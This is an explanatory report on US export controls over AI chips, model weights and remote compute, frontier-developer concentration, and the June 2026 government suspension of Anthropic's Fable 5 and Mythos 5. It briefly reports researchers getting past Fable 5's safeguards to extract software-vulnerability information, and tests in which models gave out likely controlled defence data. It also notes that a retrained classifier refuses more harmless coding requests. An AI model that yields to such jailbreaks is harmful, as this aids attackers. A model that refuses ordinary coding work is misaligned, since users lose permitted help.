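# Who gets access to frontier AI models under export controls and trade barriers

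## What counts as access to a frontier model, and what can restrict it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. A handful of developers build such models, most of them in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). Customers of the leading American models send text over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, and the servers send text back. Because customers do not receive a copy of the model, the developer can cut off access for one customer or a whole country.

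Trade law now affects who may be such a customer. The United States has intermittently widened its controls on AI chips bound for China since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In June 2026, the United States used export controls for the first time to cut foreigners off from finished models. Other governments have their own rules, developers choose to turn some customers away, and in many places the main obstacle is money.

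### Chips, weights and API access

A country said to "have" frontier AI may have the chips to train a model, the weights to run one, or access to a model that someone else runs.

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it performs well. At the frontier, this takes thousands of specialised processors working for weeks or months. Whoever holds the chips can train a model on data they choose and run any model whose weights they have. A seller cannot take back a chip installed in another country, but a government can refuse the next shipment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, also claims authority over chips already delivered. Under its November 2026 rule on remote access, putting them to a forbidden use counts as a new transfer that needs permission, as the law firm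 WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A company can also rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre instead of buying its own, for as long as the owner agrees. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips appear to have done this a great deal in the mid-2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which quickly joined the top ten importers of AI chips while Chinese demand fell.

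A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes all three uses. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Holders still depend on the developer for the next version and cannot independently verify what the developer trained the model to do. The Substack writer okhodjaev (2026) considers this, in one respect, a deeper dependency than relying on a revocable service, "because it never announces itself by switching off."

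API access, the use of a model through requests to the provider's servers, has the fewest requirements for the customer. Anyone with an account, an internet connection and some money can use the newest model without a data centre. API access is also the easiest of the three to withdraw. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it switched off its two newest models for everyone for nineteen days.

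### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign destinations or persons. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial items that also have military uses. The State Department runs a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covers weapons and related technical data.

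Under the EAR, an exporter first identifies the controlled item's classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks which country group the destination belongs to. The most important group here is D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Then the exporter has to consider who will use the item. A Chinese company could otherwise avoid a control on China by taking delivery in Dubai, so since November 2023 the licence requirement for advanced chips has followed the company's headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, wherever the chips go. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still held, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). (Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules treat it alike.)

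The end use can trigger a licence requirement even where the item, destination and customer do not. BIS (2025) warned that a supplier may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that someone will use a model trained on its chips for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in a D:5 country. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, so not asking gives a supplier little protection.

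If any of these tests catches the sale and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a licence. The application's chances depend on the review policy, the stance that BIS announces in advance for a class of applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must persuade BIS to grant the licence and usually fails. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. A licence requirement can therefore mean some paperwork or something close to a ban, and BIS can move a product from one to the other without changing the list of controlled items.

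In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved sales to China of two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog. The rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's journal of new rules, requires a third-party laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list remote users in China and seven other places. The importer in China must also screen its own customers, including those who would only rent time on the chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

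BIS can also act without a public rule by sending an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about sales to China, and HSF Kramer expects BIS to keep using them when developers release new models.

These controls suit chips, which are objects that cross borders, but fit models badly. The regulations define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country, or a release of technology or source code to a foreigner. Running a calculation for a customer abroad is not an export under this definition. BIS told cloud companies this in writing in 2009 and added that they did not need to ask a customer's nationality, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL. The BIS remote-access rule departs from that advice for large amounts of AI computing.

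The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, unless the developer had published them, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). The rule's conditions for approved data-centre operators, in the Code of Federal Regulations, stated that providing API access was "not prohibited". BIS never enforced the rule, and it deleted the export-control entry for weights in November 2026.

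Whether export-control powers reach an ordinary API call remains an open legal question, but they might do so through the model's answers. If a user in a restricted country gets a model to write out controlled technical data, Just Security's contributors argue, the developer has exported that data, because the developer decides who has access and what safeguards apply. They tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions and no tricks, and each model produced information that would probably fall under the ITAR in at least one category of defence article. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, so the test shows that the problem can arise but gives little evidence of how often it does. Developers have a partial defence, because both the ITAR and the EAR exempt published information and much of what a model returns is already public. The contributors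 reply that a model can combine public facts into something no one has published. When they wrote, the agencies that administer the two sets of regulations had not issued authoritative guidance.

### Why showing can count as exporting

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?* The rule covers, for example, a foreign engineer who studies a controlled chip design in California and could take the knowledge home without shipping anything. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR 734.13* (2016) defines the person's country as their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

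Letting someone inspect equipment or plans in a way that reveals the technology counts as a release, and so does telling them about it in conversation. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide for staff at a Stanford-run physics laboratory, also lists hands-on training with controlled equipment. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status such as refugees, nor does it cover basic research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. A researcher from Shanghai with a green card may therefore be free to read a file that a colleague from the same city, on a work visa, needs a licence to see.

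The regulation covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. It therefore treats using a program differently from seeing how it works, and a customer who types a question into a chatbot never sees the weights. The rule affects developers more than customers, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals who work with internal models, which may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards. Just Security recommends the written control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which include logs, screening, and limits on who can open what.

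The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also based on nationality. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

### Four sources of restriction

The buyer's government, as well as the seller's, can restrict access to a model. It can ban a foreign model, require that data stay in the country, or put conditions on the hardware. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such governments also have a motive unrelated to US policy, which is to protect customer data. A bank that scores loans through a foreign API, for example, sends customer data every working day to a jurisdiction whose disclosure rules it does not control.

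A developer's own terms can also restrict access. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, which excludes Russia and Belarus, and warns that it may suspend accounts used from anywhere else. Sanctions and export law influence such lists, but the lists are company policy, and a company can change them overnight without a hearing or a comment period. Okhodjaev rightly complains that commentators routinely confuse these terms with export law.

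Cost is the least visible of the four, since nobody has to announce it. API customers pay by use. Running a large open-weight model requires servers and staff to maintain them, and most states cannot afford to train a frontier model. A developer may also have to pay to comply with local law, check customers, set up billing and support the language before it earns anything in a new country, and these costs do not depend on how much it later sells.

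Any one of the four restrictions can block access on its own, and their remedies have little in common. For example, a licence application does not change a developer's terms, and a cheaper model does not help where there is a ban.

### A company in Jakarta

Suppose a logistics company in Jakarta, 60 per cent owned by a company headquartered in Shenzhen, wants to use an American frontier model through an API to draft contracts and write software. A competitor across the street, with only Indonesian owners, wants the same service.

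| Check | Chinese-majority firm | Locally owned firm |
|---|---|---|
| US lists of barred parties | Must not appear on one | Same |
| A US order on the model itself | Stops it, if one is in force and covers foreigners | Same |
| Controlled technology in the answers | Depends on the subject, and on where the reader is and of what nationality | Same |
| Chips the model runs on | If they are outside the US, its use counts towards the remote-access threshold | Does not count, unless it supplies models to firms under Chinese parents |
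| Indonesian law | Applies | Same |
| Developer's country list | Indonesia must be on it | Same |
| Developer's ownership rule | Refusal, where the developer has such a rule | Passes |
| Price | Must be able to pay | Same |

Only two rows differ, and the ownership rule is likely to be the deciding one. Since September 2025, for example, Anthropic has refused any company more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. A developer without such a rule could take the Shenzhen-controlled firm as a customer.

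The restriction in the chips row would seldom stop a single logistics company. The remote-access rule starts at 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the EAR's measure of computing power, summed over chips), equivalent to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to National Law Review, and it does not cover data centres inside the United States. A developer that served many such customers from a site in Malaysia would be more exposed to the rule, since a licence is also required when remote access is used to train or supply models for D:5 companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

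Some ownership is harder to classify than a 60 per cent stake held in Shenzhen. The BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Jones Day reads it as also covering firms that individuals in D:5 countries own or control. On the narrower reading, a private investor in Shanghai who holds shares personally might not count as a parent company, though suppliers must still ask data centres about such owners.

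The two firms' positions would have been closer if they had wanted chips. The Chinese-majority firm has been subject to the licence requirement since 2023. Its competitor became subject to a licence requirement on 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia and four other countries, except to recipients with American parent companies. Either firm could have downloaded an open-weight model without a US export licence.

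The table assumes that the developer sells in Indonesia, but many developers do not sell everywhere they lawfully could. One explanation is that more productive developers, which deliver more model quality per dollar, can recover the fixed cost of entry in more countries and so reach more markets. The other is that what a developer spends on testing, safeguards, security and compliance determines which markets governments and customers will let it into, and which it is willing to enter.

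## Who builds the most capable models, and how do chip controls shape the list?

Few companies beyond OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete for the lead in frontier AI. Alibaba launched its newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Many more organisations build strong models without leading. How open the field looks depends on whether one counts companies or countries.

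### Many developers, two countries

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each participant's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

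The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the whole AI supply chain on this scale, from models down to minerals. The last column below converts some of the scores into the equivalent number of equal-sized participants.

| What is counted | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model providers, by usage on one platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
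| Cloud companies, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Home countries of frontier developers, 2023 | about 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Home countries of frontier developers, 2026 to July | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

Frontier development is less concentrated by company than most industries that worry competition agencies. Its concentration by country rose over three years, from the equivalent of three or four countries with equal shares to the equivalent of fewer than two. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample, American organisations released 68, and the rest of the world released 17.

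The rise to 5,539 is less certain than the 2025 counts, which put that year's country index between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 models divide. More than half of the rise since 2023 therefore came in the first seven months of 2026. Akimitsu had only 23 models for those months and calls the figure provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly 5,539. If two of the 16 had come from the second-place country, the index would have been about 4,930.

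The word "frontier" also covers more here than it does elsewhere. Akimitsu took the sample from the research institute Epoch AI and gives no capability cutoff alongside the counts. A single year could not produce 164 models at or near the highest capability. A company that releases ten models also counts ten times as much as a company that releases one better model. The figures are good evidence that strong models come overwhelmingly from two countries, but poor evidence of which one leads.

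Usage leans further towards China. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 and American models about 33 per cent. Akimitsu warns that these figures are a snapshot of one platform. They exclude businesses that contract directly with OpenAI or Google, so they probably understate the American share.

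Chip supply is far more concentrated than model development. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wants to influence who builds frontier models could therefore deal with a handful of chip suppliers instead of dozens of developers. The United States can reach suppliers abroad through its foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment.

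### Four years of chip controls

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, and also covered chipmaking equipment. A chip was covered only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for Chinese customers that kept the processing power but had a slower link between chips.

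A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed limit and judged chips mainly by processing power, so the H800 needed a licence too. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made these changes, which took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes in it, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time. BIS also extended the controls to more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

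In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it.

Up to this point BIS had aimed at China and at countries through which chips might reach it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025 in its last week, applied to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined new chip controls with a control on model weights, and it sorted destinations into three tiers:

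- The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips almost freely. For certain shipments the recipient had to certify that it would not pass the chips, or rented time on them, to anyone outside the group. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, this certificate had to reach BIS before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million TPP, which is about 16,000 H100s.
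- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, faced a licence requirement and a ceiling on total imports of 790 million TPP per country to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and data-centre operators that BIS had vetted had separate allowances.
- China, Russia, Macau and the other arms-embargoed destinations stayed under a presumption of denial.

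The limits on the middle tier would have affected the list of developers most. A company in Warsaw or Bangalore could have bought enough chips to build a respectable model, but a national ceiling of 50,000 H100s, shared among all buyers in the country, would have made it hard for anyone there to keep up with American labs.

The tiers were never enforced. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Industry and allied governments protested, and days before that date the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came eighteen months later. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime companies could not tell whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

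The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 (TPP 15,832) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 (36,000) does not.

The opening had other limits. The testing laboratory must be in the United States and free of control from China or another arms-embargoed country, though it may test a sample from each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A seller may ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States.

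By November 2026 Nvidia, at least, had stopped even this trade. Hürriyet Daily News reported the company's statement that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, and linked the decision to a harder line on China after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left.

### The remote-access rule

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued over which chips could enter China, Chinese companies were renting chips elsewhere. BIS responded with a rule on remote access, which it announced on 15 November 2026. The rule was published in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists it as document 2026-23529. It took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster and Holland &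 Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As an interim final rule, it binds companies at once, but BIS is collecting comments until January 2027 and may still amend it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale read this unusual arrangement as a sign that the government had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

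**The threshold.** A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step in AI arithmetic, and multiplying by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second once each multiply-accumulate counts as two, and 989.5 × 16 gives 15,832. National Law Review worked out what the threshold means in hardware:

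| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573.6 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.2 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3.1 | 4 |

Four racks of Nvidia's B300 chips are therefore enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let one customer in the middle tier buy more than twice as much every year without a licence. However, the Diffusion Rule counted shipments to a customer, while the new rule counts access by covered companies.

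A data centre in Johor with 10,000 H100s could rent 100 of them to each of seven Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, because those 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP. An eighth such customer would bring the total to 12.7 million, and anyone who then knowingly supplied the data centre with advanced chips would need a licence. Splitting the customers between two buildings would not avoid the licence requirement if the sites shared resources and balanced work as one system, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, even if the link is only digital.

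An older provision, from 2023, may cover smaller data centres. It requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says this phrase has always covered data centres whose exclusive or primary remote user is such a company, and it defines primary as using more than half of total computing power. A site that rents 250 of its 400 H100s to one Beijing company is far below 12 million TPP, but on this reading its supplier has needed a licence since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

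The claim about the past is hard to reconcile with BIS's record. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed the advice it had given cloud companies in 2009, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. A supplier that relied on the old advice has a good argument, but it would have to make it to BIS, which also decides its future licence applications.

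Most of the work falls on sellers, who must now also check the data centre's customers. To show that it lacked "knowledge", a seller must obtain the data centre's screening records and be able to give them to BIS. The records must show whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

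The seller must also tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This duty applies to whoever holds the chips. WilmerHale notes that it covers operators who had no part in importing them, and that American companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad.

Data centres that already served covered companies at this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption covers an online retailer's suggestions but not a system that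 generates new content.

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with them. This requirement is separate from the threshold. BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent to these countries will reach prohibited users. It judges each application on American security interests, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. Recipients with an American parent are exempt only if the supplier reports every transaction monthly, including the parties, their parents, the product, the quantity and the TPP. Holland & Knight's summary also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, but the other law firms' summaries list only the five countries.

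BIS can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions or a worse export-control status for governments that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A local developer in Jakarta or São Paulo needs American permission to buy advanced chips, while an American cloud company in the same city needs only a supplier that files reports.

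A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled unless the factory could show otherwise. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to do so, and requires a licence for data-centre chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Only designers from certain countries can become authorised. Israel is not one of those countries, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for companies there.

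### The gap inside the United States

This rule does not limit how many H100s a Chinese company can rent in Virginia. It restricts exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. As National Law Review points out, none of these terms covers chips that American manufacturers deliver to a data centre in Virginia, because the chips never leave the United States.

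An American cloud company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a customer in Shenzhen from its site in Malaysia, but the rule does not apply if it rents the same chips to the same customer from Virginia. BIS may find this gap more tolerable than the Malaysian one was because American courts and inspectors can easily reach a site in the United States. But a customer who wants to train a model cares much more about computing power than about where the chips are.

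Congress could close the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud access to controlled technology. BIS lobbied for the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale regards the lobbying as a weakness in the new rule, since an agency that asked Congress for a power has trouble arguing that it already had it. A court might uphold the parts of the rule that restrict chip shipments and strike down the parts that regulate a service. Nobody had tested the question in court when the rule took effect.

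China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has used such measures before, putting gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, under export licensing in 2023 and banning its sale to the United States in 2024. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium.

Akimitsu explains why losing an input such as gallium hurts more than paying extra for it. When the price of an input rises by 1 per cent, the cost of the finished product rises by 1 per cent multiplied by the input's share of total cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about a tenth of a per cent, but without gallium the factory cannot make the chip at all. This reasoning applies only partly to American controls on AI processors, because processors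 are a large part of what a model costs. If a Chinese developer finds smuggled or rented chips at a higher price, the cost of its model rises by almost the same percentage.

### Setback or spur to efficiency?

Since 2022, supporters of the controls have argued that they slow Chinese developers down, critics have argued that they force those developers to do more with less computing power, and both sides have evidence.

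Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, which trains its own models, told investors on 18 November 2026 that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned the next day that the rule could affect some of its planned data centres abroad. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Hürriyet Daily News that Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia chips.

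Executives seldom volunteer bad news on an earnings call, so Lau's remark deserves some weight, although it was a forecast made within days of the rule's release. It also suggests that the earlier controls were less effective than they looked, since a Chinese company that had lost access to advanced chips in 2022 would have had little access left to lose in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips in overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If that is right, the new rule is much more restrictive than any before it, and the years from 2022 to 2026 show only the effects of partial controls.

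People who think the controls backfired usually cite DeepSeek first. In December 2024 the company reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The H800's main handicap was its slow link to other chips, so the engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

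That detail supports both sides, because the engineers found an ingenious way round the restriction but had to give up about 15 per cent of every chip's processing units to do it. V3 is also weak evidence about what Chinese developers can do without good chips, because the H800 had the H100's processing power and was legal to sell to China until late 2023. The model does show that a well-run team could get very far on chips that the first version of the controls allowed.

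Critics can also point out that, after three years of controls, Chinese organisations released more of the models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample than American ones did. But nobody knows how many they would have released with unrestricted access, and a count of models is a poor guide to their quality. Chinese companies have also been spending heavily. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose by 60 per cent in a year, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, but this is the company's own claim and compares the chip only with Chinese rivals.

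It is harder to show that the controls caused the efficiency. Every developer has a reason to save computing power, since a cheaper training run leaves money for a larger one. Scarcity strengthens that reason, and DeepSeek's engineers were plainly responding to an American limit in their work on the H800's link. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could adopt them and apply them to many more chips, and an efficiency gain that both sides share does little to close a gap in hardware.

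The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their expenses without keeping them out of the leading group. The length of the delay is uncertain, and estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models reflect talent, data and spending as well as chips.

The remote-access rule gives a better test, because it restricts a route Chinese companies had come to rely on. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or roughly 57 days on 2,048 H800s. A cluster of 757 H100s, one chip short of the rule's threshold, would need about 154 days for the same work. This assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips, that the data centre has no other covered customers and that it is large enough for the developer to use less than half of it. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of late-2024 size offshore in five months without a licence. For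 the much larger training runs of 2026, it would need a licence, its own chips or rented chips in the United States.

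## How does the United States restrict access to the models themselves?

Chip controls affect who can build a frontier model. Before June 2026, the United States had written only one rule about who could receive a finished model, and BIS never enforced it.

### A control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under a new classification, 4E091. BIS would presume denial of a licence to export them, except to the rule's 18 partner countries. It would normally have refused a licence to an American developer that wanted to give its best model to an Indian bank to run on the bank's own servers. The bank could still have used the model through the developer's API, which the rule did not restrict.

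Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry as gone from May 2025, when the Trump administration said it was dropping the rule, but WilmerHale dates the formal rescission to November 2026. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when the government decided in June 2026 to restrict a finished model. The entry would have been little help, because customers were using that model without receiving its weights.

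### From voluntary review to shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give agencies access to new models up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use (S&P Global, 2026). HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The order left agencies to decide later which models would count as "covered frontier models", so no criteria had been published when Anthropic launched its next models a week after the signing.

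According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling work on a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

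Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to produce information about software weaknesses. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June to say that users could jailbreak the models, or get round their safeguards.

The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official recalls hours of failed attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic recalls a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately.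 That was nearly three hours after the deadline the source described.

The order was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. The requirement covered a designer in Paris, a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign staff without green cards, but American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models.

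Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, but by about 10 p.m. the company had switched Fable 5 off for everyone, saying that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users next time, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only them.

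Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In it, he removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The annex listed more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

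For four days, the government allowed access to the version with fewer safeguards while still restricting Fable 5, which had more. This is understandable, because officials can vet a hundred known organisations but not the hundreds of millions of users that Anthropic said Fable 5 had.

OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, a limited release the same day, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) notes. After showing the government what the model could do, OpenAI began, at the government's request, with a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which quotes the company without naming it. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Axios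 reports that the company also called the reviews unsustainable.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6. Their wording blurs the difference between an order and a request, although two weeks after the Anthropic letter, a developer had good reason to take a request seriously.

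The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It offered to have staff work alongside government testers and to provide a "significant compute allocation" for the testing.

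| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, where Anthropic sells | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None, though the order barred only foreign persons | None, though the order barred only foreign persons |
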